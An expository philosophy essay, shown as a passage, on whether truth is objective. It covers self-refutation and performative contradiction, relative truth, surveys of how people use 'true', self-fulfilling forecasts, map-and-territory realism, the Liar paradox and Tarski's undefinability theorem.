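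Sextus, Nāgārjuna and Wittgenstein all argue with other people, and some philosophers think that anyone who argues, or even asserts something, has already accepted that there is objective truth. In Mackie's version of this idea, claims such as "I believe nothing" are operationally self-refuting, because anyone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it.

A similar argument about truth starts from the premise that to assert something is to present it as true. Someone who asserts "nothing is true" then presents that claim as true. But Castagnoli notes that the content of a claim is supposed to falsify itself only in what Mackie calls absolute self-refutation. Operational self-refutation shows a problem for the speaker, who can escape it by saying nothing. Gamester can also reject the premise and say that to assert that snow is white is to present snow as white, without attributing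 truth to anything.

Habermas and another German philosopher, Karl-Otto Apel, developed a broader charge called performative contradiction, a conflict between what someone says and what they must accept in order to say it. Apel held that anyone who argues seriously already claims that their statements are true and accepts that others may demand reasons. Because even someone who argues against these norms relies on them, Apel thought the norms had an ultimate justification. Habermas agreed about the contradiction but did not think it gave the norms a foundation that nobody could revise.

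*Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* points out that such arguments need an extra premise, usually unstated, about the act in question. If defending a theory means applying standards neutral between cultures, then any successful defense of relativism shows that such standards exist, and so that relativism is wrong. The paper presents this account of defending a theory as plausible. A relativist will say that defending a theory only means applying standards the audience shares. Even with the premise, relativism could be indefensible without being false.

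An act can also fail in a way that reveals little about truth. *Self-Reference in Philosophical Argumentation from the Perspective of Pragmatics* (Matuszkiewicz, 2018) gives the example of a prince who promises to do whatever Machiavelli says. Machiavelli says, "Don't keep any of your promises," so the prince cannot keep this promise without breaking it. The promise is flawed, but nobody would infer that promises are impossible.

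### What an act commits a person to

Westacott (2000), in *Relativism, Truth and Implicit Commitments*, asks how anyone could show that a relativist is committed to a belief the relativist denies having. He separates two commitments that the charge of performative contradiction conflates, one to the truth of what speakers say and the other to its being true in a non-relative sense. He thinks speakers generally have the first commitment, apart from cases like haggling, but a relativist can accept this and still deny that they are committed to non-relative truth.

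Habermas must answer yes to both questions. He held that the original purpose of language is to reach understanding, and that lying and manipulation depend on this use. Westacott replies that even if a liar needs listeners who expect honesty, the liar need not have the commitments they expect. He also quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who asks why someone with other interests should not pursue them "at the cost of being slightly inconsistent".

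Westacott's own test is that an act implies a belief only if the act would make no sense without it. A person who holds a cup under a tap and turns it on presumably believes water will flow downwards. If they deny believing this, they have to give some other reason for putting the cup there, which will probably be silly. A solipsist, who thinks no other minds exist, fails the test when arguing to convince other people, because the act makes no sense unless there are other people to convince.

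A relativist does better, because there are several sensible reasons to argue for relativism without thinking it absolutely true. One is to answer the charge of incoherence, since a view can be coherent without being true. Another is to show critics that relativism follows from things they already believe. Sextus also does better, for a similar reason. At the end of the *Outlines* he says that sceptics argue out of kindness, to cure people of rash opinions, and that they use weak arguments for mild cases, as a doctor would use mild drugs. Somebody with that aim does not need to think the arguments sound, though Sextus does seem to need to believe that people's rash opinions are something to be cured.

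The test has a weakness, because people can commit themselves to things they do not believe. Someone who signs a contract without reading it is still bound by it, even if signing made sense to them for some other reason. If assertion works the same way, a relativist who asserts something takes on the commitments that come with asserting it, whatever their private reasons for speaking.

### What a speaker aims at

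The British philosopher Gareth Evans raised a difficulty of this kind in "Does Tense Logic Rest upon a Mistake?", an essay published after his death in 1980. He was discussing a theory on which the same utterance can be correct now and incorrect later. If someone says "Socrates is sitting" while Socrates sits, the theory counts the remark as correct until Socrates stands up. Evans asked what a speaker should then aim for, since the aim could hardly be to stay correct for as long as possible. He thought that people judge an action as right or wrong once and for all, and that they have to judge assertions the same way if the judgment is to help anyone decide what to say.

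The same question arises for relativism, on which a remark may be correct as one person assesses it and incorrect as another does. MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, answers it by explaining what asserting a relative truth would commit a speaker to. On his account, a person who asserts something commits to defending it against reasonable challenges and to withdrawing it if someone shows that it is untrue. For relative truths, meeting these commitments depends on whether the claim is true from the speaker's position at the time of the challenge.

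The child who said that lamb curry isn't delicious was therefore right to say so, but has to take the remark back as an adult who loves curry. Evans's speaker can aim to say what is true from their present position, and be prepared to withdraw it if that position changes. This gives speakers a definite aim, but an odd one when they can foresee the change. A child who knows that everyone in the family comes to love curry at twenty would say now that it isn't delicious while expecting to have to retract that, without expecting to learn anything new about curry. This is odd but not contradictory, and it is enough for MacFarlane's purposes that people could speak this way.

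If so, asserting something does not by itself commit a speaker to objective truth, but it doesn't follow that there is none. In *Assessment-Sensitivity*, Wright (2016) observes that MacFarlane's relativism can apply to some kinds of talk and not others, and that MacFarlane, unlike Protagoras, is not making a general claim about the nature of truth. A person who asserts that the moon has craters may well commit to defending the claim whatever anyone's standards are.

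### How people use the word "true"

Apel and Habermas make claims about what every speaker presupposes, and other philosophers often assume that "true" ordinarily means fitting the facts. Reuter and Brun (2022) tested that assumption in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*. They gave each of 91 people one of two stories and asked whether the character's statement was true or false. In one story, Maria tells a friend that a Rolex she bought years ago is in her safe, but a burglar has stolen it without her knowledge. In the other, Jill told Robert she would go to a party, so he says she is there, but she has changed her plans.

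A second study, with 94 people, reversed the stories. Robert has forgotten that Jill said she would *not* go. He says she is there, which turns out to be true. Maria has forgotten buying the watch and says she does not have it, which is correct because of the burglary.

| Story | Does the answer fit what the speaker had learned? | Does it fit the facts? | Share who called it "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
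| Party, first study | Yes | No | 59.6% |
| Rolex, first study | Yes | No | 56.8% |
| Party, second study | No | Yes | 65.2% |
| Rolex, second study | No | Yes | 35.4% |

If everyone used "true" to mean correspondence with reality, the first two figures would be near zero and the last two near 100%. Reuter and Brun conclude that the word is ambiguous, because some people use it this way and others use it to mean coherence with the speaker's other beliefs.

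People might instead have answered a different question, such as whether Maria was being honest. Reuter and Brun checked this in a third study with 137 people, using the first Rolex story. When they asked one group only whether Maria's answer was true, 71.1% said it was. They asked a second group the same question, but only after asking whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge. Everyone agreed that she had, and 51.1% said her answer was true. This suggests that some people had been thinking about honesty, although the drop was marginally significant. When they asked a third group whether her answer was "correct", 44.7% said yes, so honesty is probably not the whole explanation.

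The wording of the question matters a great deal. In *Truth and Perspective*, Ricciardi and Reuter compared six versions, from "Has Maria said the truth?" to "Is it true that Tom is at the party?" About half of the participants said yes when the question mentioned the speaker, but almost everyone said no when it mentioned only the claim. Very few people seem willing to say it is true that Tom is at the party when they know he is somewhere else. Those who call Maria's *answer* true may be giving her credit for a reasonable reply. Ricciardi and Reuter also consider other possible explanations, such as that people judge "true" relative to what the speaker knew, or unconsciously replace it with "truthful".

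People associate truth with honesty. In *Tracing Truth Through Conceptual Scaling*, Huber, Künstle and Reuter asked 149 people to list features of "truth", "true" or "falsehood". About 70% of those given "truth" or "true" mentioned honesty or something like it, and only about 40% mentioned facts or reality. But when another 194 people judged which words were most similar to one another, their answers fitted the correspondence theory best, authenticity next and coherence worst. Reason's *The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Cognition* that used the same method and contacted 128 participants again three months later. Of these, 68 called a mistaken but sincere answer false and 60 called it true, and their earlier judgments about the words modestly predicted which they chose.

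A speaker's purpose also affects whether people judge a claim true, even when they know all the facts. In an example from Boston College, 114 people attend an event. One source reports 109 and another reports 100. People are likely to count the report of 100 as true, even though it is less accurate, because they take it as an estimate.

These experiments can show that philosophers are wrong about how people talk, and they make it risky to say what every speaker presupposes when calling something true. They can also explain why two people who agree about what happened still argue about whether a statement was "true". *Intuitive Theories of Truth* (Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, 2026) compares people's ideas about truth to their ideas about physics, which work for everyday purposes but do not exactly match the laws of nature. It separates the question of how people judge truth from how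 they ought to define it.

The experiments cannot show that truth consists in coherence. No matter how many people call Maria's answer true, the watch is not in the safe, and the participants know this from the story. Whether her answer fits her other beliefs is also a question of fact, about Maria. A survey can't even fully separate fit with the facts from fit with one's own beliefs, since people who answer "Is it true that Tom is at the party?" have only their own beliefs about Tom to go on. Reuter and Brun make this point to explain why they asked about the speaker's answer instead. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask people whether something they firmly believe could still be false. A person who says yes distinguishes truth from coherence with their own beliefs.

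### The price of having no thesis

A person who asserts nothing about truth cannot be wrong about it, and cannot be refuted by an argument from self-application, but they also haven't disagreed with anyone. Suppose someone remarks that truth is only a construction and, when a listener asks whether that is true, replies that they were not asserting anything. The listener can still believe that the moon has craters, and that this is objectively true, without contradicting anything the speaker is willing to assert.

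If a sceptic asks someone why they are so sure of a belief, and they find that they have no good answer, they have a reason to be less sure and to doubt whether they know the belief to be true. But this doesn't give them a reason to think that it cannot be true.

Sextus presents his arguments that nothing is true as a counterweight to the arguments that something is true, which he thinks his readers already find convincing. Readers sometimes treat his arguments against truth as his conclusion, but if someone came to him persuaded that truth does not exist, his method would require him to argue that it does.

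## The view that claims made inside a system can be true of it

Realists can accept that brains, languages and cultures produce every claim, an observation that leads other people to give up on truth. They hold that some of these claims are still objectively true, because what causes a claim is different from what makes it true.

Suppose an electronic thermometer hangs in a small, well-insulated room. Its circuits give off a little heat, which warms the room from 20.0 to 20.1 degrees. The display reads 20.1. The thermometer is part of the room and has changed the temperature it measures, but the reading is correct. It would be wrong only as a measure of how warm the room would be without the thermometer.

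The temperature also helps cause the reading, but causing a reading is different from making it true. A toy thermometer in the same room with "20.1" painted on it would also be right today, although the room's temperature had nothing to do with what the toymaker painted. If the room cools to 18 degrees tomorrow, only the real thermometer will still be right. Its mechanism explains why people can rely on it, but the temperature of the room determines whether a reading is correct on any given day.

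Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, makes a similar point about a calculator that displays 4 when someone enters 2+2. The wiring explains the display, but a full explanation also has to mention that 2+2 is 4, because engineers designed the wiring to follow arithmetic. Franklin criticizes sociologists of science such as David Bloor, who in Franklin's account treats causes and reasons as rivals, so that a social explanation of a scientist's belief leaves no role for the evidence. The calculator's right answers need both kinds of explanation, although a fault in the wiring is enough to explain a wrong one.

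In *A Realist View of Logic, Physics, and History*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1966) emphasizes that people make theories, which he compares to the honey that bees make, store and eat. But people do not make the facts by making theories about them. An English speaker can explain in English what it takes for a German sentence about the color of grass to be true, but Popper points out that the fact itself is in neither language.

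### A map drawn on the ground it maps

A thermometer gives only one number, and it may seem less likely that part of a system could describe the whole system. In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined an exact map of England drawn on English soil. The map is part of the surface of England, so if it shows every detail, it must show itself. The smaller map inside it must also show itself, and so on without end. If any map in the series had no map inside it, the mapmaker would have left something out.

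A simpler case shows how the series works. Suppose someone paints a map of a 100-meter garden path on the path itself. The scale is 1 to 100 and the map starts 9.9 meters from the gate, so a spot *x* meters from the gate appears on the map at 9.9 + *x*/100 meters. A bench at 40 meters appears at 10.3 meters. The map runs from 9.9 to 10.9 meters, so its image of itself should run from 9.999 to 10.009 meters, a length of one centimeter. The next image would be a tenth of a millimeter long.

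All these images contain the spot ten meters from the gate. The map's image of that spot is 9.9 + 0.1 = 10 meters from the gate, at the spot itself, so a dot painted there and labeled "you are here" would be correct.

No one can paint the whole series. Royce agreed that people could never make his perfect map, although he did not think the idea was contradictory. He used it to illustrate the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection as one whose members can be paired one to one with the members of only a part of it. The painter of the garden map can leave the small strip blank, or label it "map", and the bench will still be in the right place. Royce found "nothing puzzling" about an ordinary, rough map of England lying on English ground. The endless series is a problem only if the map has to be complete, and a claim can be true without being complete.

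### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Painting the map changed the path slightly but did not move the bench. Some claims have a much larger effect on what they describe. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts light traffic on a road. Drivers switch to that road, which makes the prediction wrong. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of effect made reliable economic forecasts impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did.

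A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts and still be correct. Suppose the turnout in an election, in percent, is always 40 plus one fifth of the published forecast, because some people are more willing to vote if they expect others to. Forecasts of 60 and 40 would be wrong, because they would produce turnouts of 52 and 48. But a forecast of 50 would produce a turnout of 50, so it would be correct. Mathematicians call 50 a fixed point of this rule, because applying the rule to 50 gives 50.

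In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that under quite general conditions there is a public forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that it is enough for the outcome to stay within fixed limits and to change continuously, without jumps, as the forecast changes.

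1. Turnout is always between 0 and 100. If the forecast is 0, turnout is therefore at least as high as the forecast, and if the forecast is 100, turnout is at most as high.
2. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100, turnout therefore starts at or above it and ends at or below it.
3. If turnout never jumps, it must equal the forecast somewhere in between.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to drawing a line from the left side of a square to the right, which nobody can do without crossing the diagonal or lifting the pencil. The proof for several quantities at once requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

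A published forecast of voter turnout can be correct even if people are less likely to vote when they expect a high turnout. If turnout falls smoothly as the forecast rises, so that it equals 100 percent minus the forecast, a forecast of 50 percent is correct. But if the response is abrupt, so that turnout is 80 percent when the forecast is below 50 percent and 20 percent otherwise, every published forecast is wrong.

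| How turnout depends on the forecast | Forecast 40 | Forecast 50 | Forecast 60 | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 plus one fifth of the forecast | 48 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| 100 minus the forecast | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 80 if the forecast is below 50, otherwise 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 | None |

Critics doubt that real people meet the condition. The cosmologist John D. Barrow argued in a 1998 letter that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to choices, since a person either votes or doesn't. He was right about the theorem, but the error may be tiny. If raising the forecast by one voter never changes the turnout by more than one voter, some forecast will miss by at most one voter. Large jumps in turnout are a more serious problem, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some social scientists think the 1954 results rarely apply because of such jumps. Jordan's *On the predictability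 of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. This limits what the forecaster can know, but a lucky guess of 50 would still be correct.

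If the rule has a jump, randomness can help only to a limited extent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters who choose among forecasts at random can always match outcomes on average, even across many groups of people, without assuming continuity. Suppose a forecaster facing the contrary voters tosses a coin before each election to decide whether to publish 49.9 or 50. Over many elections, the average forecast and the average turnout will both be about 50. But turnout is always 80 or 20, so every forecast misses by about 30 points. Perdomo warns that forecasts can meet his standard while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The question of truth concerns the individual forecasts, which are all false in this example.

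There is still a truth about turnout in such a case. If the forecaster publishes 50, turnout will be 20, and an onlooker who privately writes down "20" is right. Publishing 20 instead would have made it false. The problem is with announcing the claim, as when someone shouts "I'm not shouting". Forecasters can sometimes avoid this problem by publishing a conditional claim. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of climate forecasts that predict the average temperature for each of several levels of air pollution. People may pollute less after reading them, but that does not make the predictions for the other levels wrong.

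Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a different difficulty, because more than one forecast may be correct if published. If a trusted analyst announces that a bank will fail, its customers withdraw their money and it fails. If the analyst announces that the bank is safe, they leave their money there and it survives. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that a predictor scored only on accuracy could therefore choose among self-fulfilling answers on grounds other than accuracy. An accurate record would not show that its forecasts matched what would have happened without them.

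The forecast "the bank will fail" can be objectively true even if the bank fails only because people believe the forecast. Their belief causes the bank to fail, and the failure makes the forecast true. If a fire had destroyed the bank before anyone heard the forecast, the forecast would have been just as true. "Does not depend on anyone's believing the claim" therefore has to mean that the claim's truth does not consist in people believing it. Belief can still help cause the events that the claim describes.

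### The argument that there are only models

Some people think this line of argument is mistaken because it treats rooms, paths and banks as something other than models. In the online discussion that compared our notion of truth to our notion of pizza, one contributor argues that whenever people try to point to something real, they end up pointing to another model. A face in a cloud is only a way of seeing the cloud, but "cloud" is itself shorthand for a mass of water droplets. "Water" is a chemist's model of certain atoms, and "atom" is a physicist's model of something else. Even the claim that there must be some reality beyond our models is a thought in someone's head.

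1. To describe a reality beyond our models, a person has to use a model.
2. So whatever the person describes is part of a model.
3. So nobody can talk about anything except models.

Another contributor replies that people invented the word "moon" but not the moon itself. The word is invented and has four letters, but neither fact is true of the moon. This is a good reply to line 2, which treats a feature of the description as a feature of the thing described. A description of the moon consists of words or thoughts, but it doesn't follow that the moon does.

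The first contributor also argues that realists need an endless nest of models, because each claim that a model matches reality belongs to a larger model. But someone who says that the moon has craters needs only one model, of the moon. They can also claim that this model is accurate, and that this second claim is accurate too, but the original claim doesn't get its meaning from the later ones. The series is as harmless as the series of truths that T-In produces from "snow is white".

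The Australian philosopher David Stove thought versions of this argument were everywhere. In 1985 he held a competition to find the worst argument in the world, giving equal weight to how bad the argument was and how widely philosophers accepted it. He awarded himself the prize. According to Franklin, the winning argument was that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only through our own forms of perception or concepts, so we cannot know things as they are in themselves. Stove parodied it by arguing that we can eat oysters only under the physical and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves.

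The argument is appealing partly because the phrase "things as they are in themselves" is ambiguous. If knowing the moon as it is in itself means knowing it without using any concepts, then nobody can do so, but this shows only that thinking about the moon requires concepts. If it means knowing what the moon is like, the conclusion that nobody can do so would be important, but the argument's premise does not support it. A person uses the concept of a crater to find out that the moon has craters, and the craters are there whether or not anyone has the concept.

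Some people accept the conclusion for the world as well as for knowledge. In *Conceptual idealism and Stove's gem* (1999), Alan Musgrave recalls the sociologist Gerard de Vries telling him after a talk that different theories have different worlds. As an example, de Vries said that new entities came into being when psychologists invented the concept of a person with an IQ two standard deviations above the mean. Musgrave replied that there must then be two ways of making babies, the usual one and psychological theorizing. De Vries had a point if he meant that a new category came into being, and schools may treat children differently once they use it. But the children already existed, and some of them would have done well on the test before the concept was invented.

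The contributor who defends the argument has better examples from physics. Newton took space and time to be independent of how anyone measures them. Einstein reached his discovery about simultaneity by asking how people could tell that two distant events happened at the same time. The contributor infers that distinguishing the map from the territory is sometimes a mistake. But physicists could also use that distinction to describe Einstein's discovery, by saying that the old map was wrong because it showed a single universal time that the territory doesn't have.

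Hilary Putnam, who had argued against equating truth with a community's norms, offered a stronger argument by asking what connects words to things. If Anna is taller than Ben, the sentence "Anna is taller than Ben" is true. It stays true if "Anna" refers to Ben, "Ben" refers to Anna and "taller" means shorter, because it then means that Ben is shorter than Anna. A theorem in logic allows much more elaborate reinterpretations of almost any theory, so even if everything people say is true, that does not settle what their words refer to. A realist will answer that causes settle it, for instance because Anna's parents gave her that name. Putnam replies that this answer is "just adding more theory", made of words that someone could also reinterpret.

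Franklin counts Putnam's reply as another version of Stove's worst argument, since it amounts to saying that we can talk about things only by using words. The philosopher David Lewis gave a more precise answer. If causes connect "Anna" to Anna, they do so whether or not anyone has a theory of how, and reinterpreting the words "cause" and "connect" doesn't change which baby the parents named. This answers Putnam, but realists still have to explain what the connection is. Franklin also concedes that how people can see, given that they have eyes, is a genuine problem, but Stove's objection is to inferring that they can't see because they have eyes.

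### How a belief comes to be about something

In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a belief to a map and the world to the territory, and calls a belief true if the territory is the way the map depicts it. He thinks people need separate words for belief and reality because their beliefs determine what they predict, but only reality determines what happens, and the two sometimes differ. Someone who firmly believes that they can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but they will still fall.

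Yudkowsky responds to the worry that people only ever compare beliefs with other beliefs by arguing that some of what is in their heads came from outside. When someone sees that their shoelace is untied, sunlight bounces off the lace into their eye and changes the shape of molecules in the retina, which sets off nerve signals in a pattern that the brain recognizes. Even if they were sure the lace was tied, they change their mind because the shoelace itself has affected what is in their head.

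This account distinguishes truth from successful prediction. In an expanding universe, a particle of light can travel so far that it can never again affect anything on Earth. Yudkowsky thinks the claim that it still exists is true, although no future observation from here could confirm it. He notes that one hardly needs the word "true" for single claims, since one can say "Jane believes the sky is blue, and the sky is blue". The word is useful for general lessons, such as that travelers with accurate maps are more likely to reach the airport on time.

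The researcher Abram Demski likes the comparison with maps but thinks it leaves out the most puzzling part. Ink on paper is a map of Paris because people draw it and read it as one. If beliefs are maps in the head, it seems that a little person inside must read them, and that person's beliefs would need a reader too. Resemblance isn't enough to make a map about a city, because Paris also resembles the map and nobody thinks that Paris is about the map. Many things match by accident, and a false belief may match something other than what it is about. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks they are in London can have detailed beliefs about their surroundings that are all wrong.

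Demski answers with teleosemantics, the theory that a symbol is about whatever some process has adjusted it to reflect accurately. People change a map to fit the city, not the city to fit the map, so the map is about the city. A thermometer is about the air temperature because its maker adjusted the scale until the readings were right. If sunlight makes it read 35°C in a cool room, the reading is still about the air temperature, so it is false.

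One commenter worries that this only moves the problem, since the thermometer's maker had to have thoughts about temperature, and those thoughts also need explaining. Another replies that some adjusting does not require a mind, since natural selection could favor frogs whose brains respond to flies. Lies are also hard for the theory to explain, because a liar chooses words to mislead. Demski suggests that the words keep their meaning because the wider community generally uses and corrects them with accuracy in mind.

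This theory explains meaning in terms of what symbols are for, so a defender of the usefulness account might welcome it. But the purpose here is accuracy, and as with the sailors' chart, people's interests do not settle whether a symbol is accurate. The theory also helps explain what is odd about an analyst who announces that a bank will fail in order to *make* it fail. The analyst is changing the world to fit the words, which people usually do with plans and commands.

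### Checking beliefs only with other beliefs

Even if beliefs are about the world, people seem able to check them only against other beliefs. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, and they can never start again in dry dock. Neurath thought people should compare statements with other statements, and that it made no sense to compare them with a reality outside language.

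The American philosopher W. V. Quine adopted the image of the ship and also described beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. If a thermometer reads 35 in a room that feels cool, a person can conclude that the thermometer is in the sun, that it is broken or that they have a fever. The reading does not settle which belief to give up, and people usually make the change that disturbs the rest of the web least. But Quine did not think this made truth relative or unreal. He held that people can, in full seriousness, judge claims to be true from within their current theory of the world, which is the only standpoint they have.

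If truth were simply agreement with other beliefs, a consistent fairy tale would be true for anyone who believed enough of it. Popper objects that if people accepted only what agreed with their earlier beliefs, they could hardly ever overturn a well-established mistake. He thinks people should give up their old beliefs when a new theory fits the facts and the old beliefs do not. He adds that people often expect a theory of truth to supply a test of which claims are true. Correspondence to the facts supplies no such test, but it can still be what people are looking for when they test their theories.

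Yudkowsky describes how beliefs can agree with one another and still be empty. In his example, a literature professor teaches that certain writers are "post-utopians" because their books show "colonial alienation", and that colonial alienation is what post-utopians' books show. Students learn to give the right exam answers, but if nothing about the books would lead anyone to apply or withhold these terms, the students have learned nothing about the books.

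The sailors are in a better position because their ship is in water. They have to stand on some planks to inspect others, but a rotten plank leaks however neatly it fits. Similarly, a person who doubts their eyes can touch the shoelace, and may be surprised. They rely on other beliefs to interpret the sensation, but they do not choose it. A circle of reasons is vicious if it would support its conclusion whatever happened, as with "this book is reliable, because it says so". Checking sight by touch is not vicious, because the two can disagree.

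Such checks can miss a shared error. If every thermometer had the same fault, comparing them would not reveal it, and an error that affected all the senses in matching ways might never be found. Many realists reply that an external world is the best explanation of why sight, touch and other people's reports agree so well. Franklin mentions this reply but finds it embarrassing how little philosophers understand about what makes one explanation better than another. The reply therefore gives people a reason to trust their senses, but not a proof. This is the problem of the criterion again. It limits what people can be sure of, but a claim can be true even if no one can be sure of it.

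Realists also have to apply their view to itself, since a human brain produced the claim that claims produced inside a system can be true of it. If the claim is right, its origin does not prevent it from being true, so it does not undermine itself. But this is weak evidence for it, because "everything in this book is true" does not undermine itself either when it appears in the book. The thermometer example is better support for anyone who agrees that the room is at 20.1 degrees. Gamester could agree about the temperature and still cite the Liar sentence as a reason to deny that the reading is true, and facts about thermometers cannot answer that objection.

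## Whether a language can state its own truth

Gamester denies truth because of the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Castagnoli mentions that the ancient Stoic Chrysippus wrote at least twelve works on the puzzle, and that the poet Philetas of Cos reportedly died from the sleepless nights it caused him. In the twentieth century it led to a theorem by Alfred Tarski about what a language can express about the truth of its own sentences.

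### How the contradiction arises

The argument needs only ordinary logic and the two rules about truth that Mackie used in his proofs. T-In lets us infer "'snow is white' is true" from "snow is white", and T-Out lets us infer the reverse. Let L be the sentence "L is not true".

1. Either L is true or L is not true.
2. Suppose L is true. By T-Out, things are as L describes, so L is not true.
3. Suppose L is not true. Then things are as L describes, so by T-In, L is true.
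4. In both cases, L is true and L is not true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives the argument in nearly this form. It adds that in standard logic a single contradiction implies every statement. For example, if L is true, then either L is true or the moon is smooth. But L is also not true, so the moon is smooth. Anyone who wants to accept the contradiction therefore has to use a different logic.

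One might say instead that L is neither true nor false. This works for "This sentence is false", since that sentence is then not false. But a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, which is what L states, so the contradiction returns. Logicians call it revenge when the words used to describe a solution can also be used to state a new version of the paradox.

Banning self-reference does not help much. It would exclude harmless sentences, and paradoxes can arise even when no sentence refers to itself directly, as when Max says "Agnes's claim is true" and Agnes says "Max's claim is not true".

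The facts can make an ordinary remark paradoxical. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), by the American philosopher Saul Kripke, gives an example in which Jones's only remark about the Watergate scandal is that most of President Nixon's assertions about it are false. Suppose that half of Nixon's other assertions about the scandal are true and half are false, and that he also says "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true". Jones's remark is then true if and only if it is false. Neither speaker need be aware of this, and nobody could discover it from the two sentences without knowing what else Nixon said.

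### When "nothing is true" becomes a Liar sentence

"Nothing is true" also applies to itself, but it is not usually paradoxical. If any other claim is true, such as "snow is white", then "nothing is true" is false. It is paradoxical only if every other claim is untrue. In that case, if it is true, then something is true, so it is false. If it isn't true, then nothing is true, so it is true.

The same thing can happen with the remark supposedly made by the Cretan prophet Epimenides, that everything Cretans say is false. The remark is false if some Cretan has ever said something true, and paradoxical if none has. Standard logic seems to rule out the paradoxical case, because the remark can't be true, so it must be false, which means some other Cretan must have said something true. The logicians Alonzo Church and Arthur Prior noticed that this is strange, since one man's remark should not guarantee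 that someone else has told the truth.

Mackie's *What Can We Learn from the Paradoxes?* answers that the proof assumes every statement is either true or not true, and never both. If no other Cretan has told the truth, nothing would count as Epimenides's remark being true or not true. Logic therefore doesn't guarantee a truthful Cretan, and seems to only if one assumes in advance that the remark isn't paradoxical.

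Mackie's own two proofs about "nothing is true" also imply that some other claim is true, since together they imply that something is true and that "nothing is true" is not. It would be remarkable if two rules could establish this without any facts. On Mackie's account of Epimenides, the proofs would fail if every other claim were untrue.

This helps truth deniers less than it may seem to. Someone who keeps both rules and denies every other truth avoids refutation only by ending up with a Liar sentence. They must also explain how "snow is white" and "snow is not white" can both be untrue. Gamester avoids the paradox by rejecting T-In.

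### Liar sentences without the word "true"

A defender of the usefulness account cannot avoid the Liar by talking about usefulness instead of truth if usefulness obeys the truth schema. Under that schema, it is useful to believe a claim exactly when things are as the claim describes. Let U be the sentence "It is not useful to believe U". Then it is useful to believe U exactly when it is not useful to believe U. The argument about L used only the two rules about truth, so it works for any other property that obeys them.

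The sugar pill example showed that usefulness does not follow these rules, so U, which says that believing U is not useful, creates no contradiction. Believing U probably does nobody any good, in which case U is right but not useful to believe. If a millionaire paid people to believe U, it would be useful to believe but wrong. However, this solution depends on separating whether U is right from whether it is useful to believe, and the usefulness account treats these as the same question.

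A property that breaks the rules is also a poor replacement for truth. If a juror learns that everything a witness said is true, and that the witness said the door was locked, the juror can conclude that the door was locked. If the juror learns only that everything the witness said is useful to believe, the juror can't conclude anything about the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar use of "true" in science, where "everything that follows from this theory is true" lets a person accept infinitely many claims at once. A pragmatist can refine usefulness, for instance to mean usefulness in the long run and for every purpose, until it nearly always satisfies the truth schema. If it satisfies the schema without exception, U becomes paradoxical again.

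To test relativism, let R be the sentence "R is true from no perspective". Suppose that the truth schema holds within each perspective, and that any sentence true from a perspective is correct in what it says about what is true from that perspective.

1. Suppose R is true from Anna's perspective. Then, judged from there, R is true from no perspective, so R is not true from Anna's perspective. This contradicts the supposition.
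2. The same argument applies to everyone else, so R is true from no perspective.
3. A relativist who has followed the argument accepts line 2 from their own perspective. But line 2 is R, so R is true from that perspective, which contradicts line 2.

The argument never moves a claim from one perspective to another. It therefore avoids a relativist's objection that truth from a perspective does not obey T-Out, since lamb curry can be delicious from Anna's perspective but not from Ben's. A relativist about taste could also reply that R is right, though not from any perspective, but a relativist about everything cannot, because something would then be the case without being the case from anyone's perspective.

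If "true for Anna" only means that Anna believes it, the truth schema fails and the paradox disappears. R then amounts to "nobody believes R", which may well be correct. But if it is, R is correct without being true for anyone, so relative truth does not cover every correct claim. Relativists can instead keep the schema and use one of the answers that logicians give to the original Liar. This is reasonable, but then making truth relative has not helped with the paradox.

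### Tarski's theorem

Tarski turned the Liar into a proof about the limits of certain languages. The theorem applies to a language under three conditions.

- The language can describe its own sentences, for example by giving each one a number and using arithmetic.
- Its logic is classical, so every sentence is either true or not true, and none is both.
- An expression for truth in the language would have to satisfy the truth schema for every sentence of the language.

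Under these conditions, no expression in the language applies to all of its true sentences and to nothing else.

The proof uses Kurt Gödel's method of numbering formulas. Some formulas contain a blank, such as "__ is even". If this is formula number 52, putting its own number in the blank gives the sentence "52 is even". Arithmetic can describe this operation because it is a fixed procedure for getting from the formula's number to the sentence's number.

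1. Suppose the language has an expression, True, that applies to exactly its true sentences.
2. It then also has the formula "Putting its own number in the blank of formula number __ gives a sentence that is not True." Suppose this is formula number 900.
3. Put 900 in the blank. The result is the sentence "Putting its own number in the blank of formula number 900 gives a sentence that is not True." Call this sentence D.
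4. Putting its own number in the blank of formula 900 gives D. So things are as D describes if and only if D is not True.
5. By the truth schema, D is True if and only if things are as D describes. So D is True if and only if it is not True.
6. This is a contradiction, so the language has no such expression.

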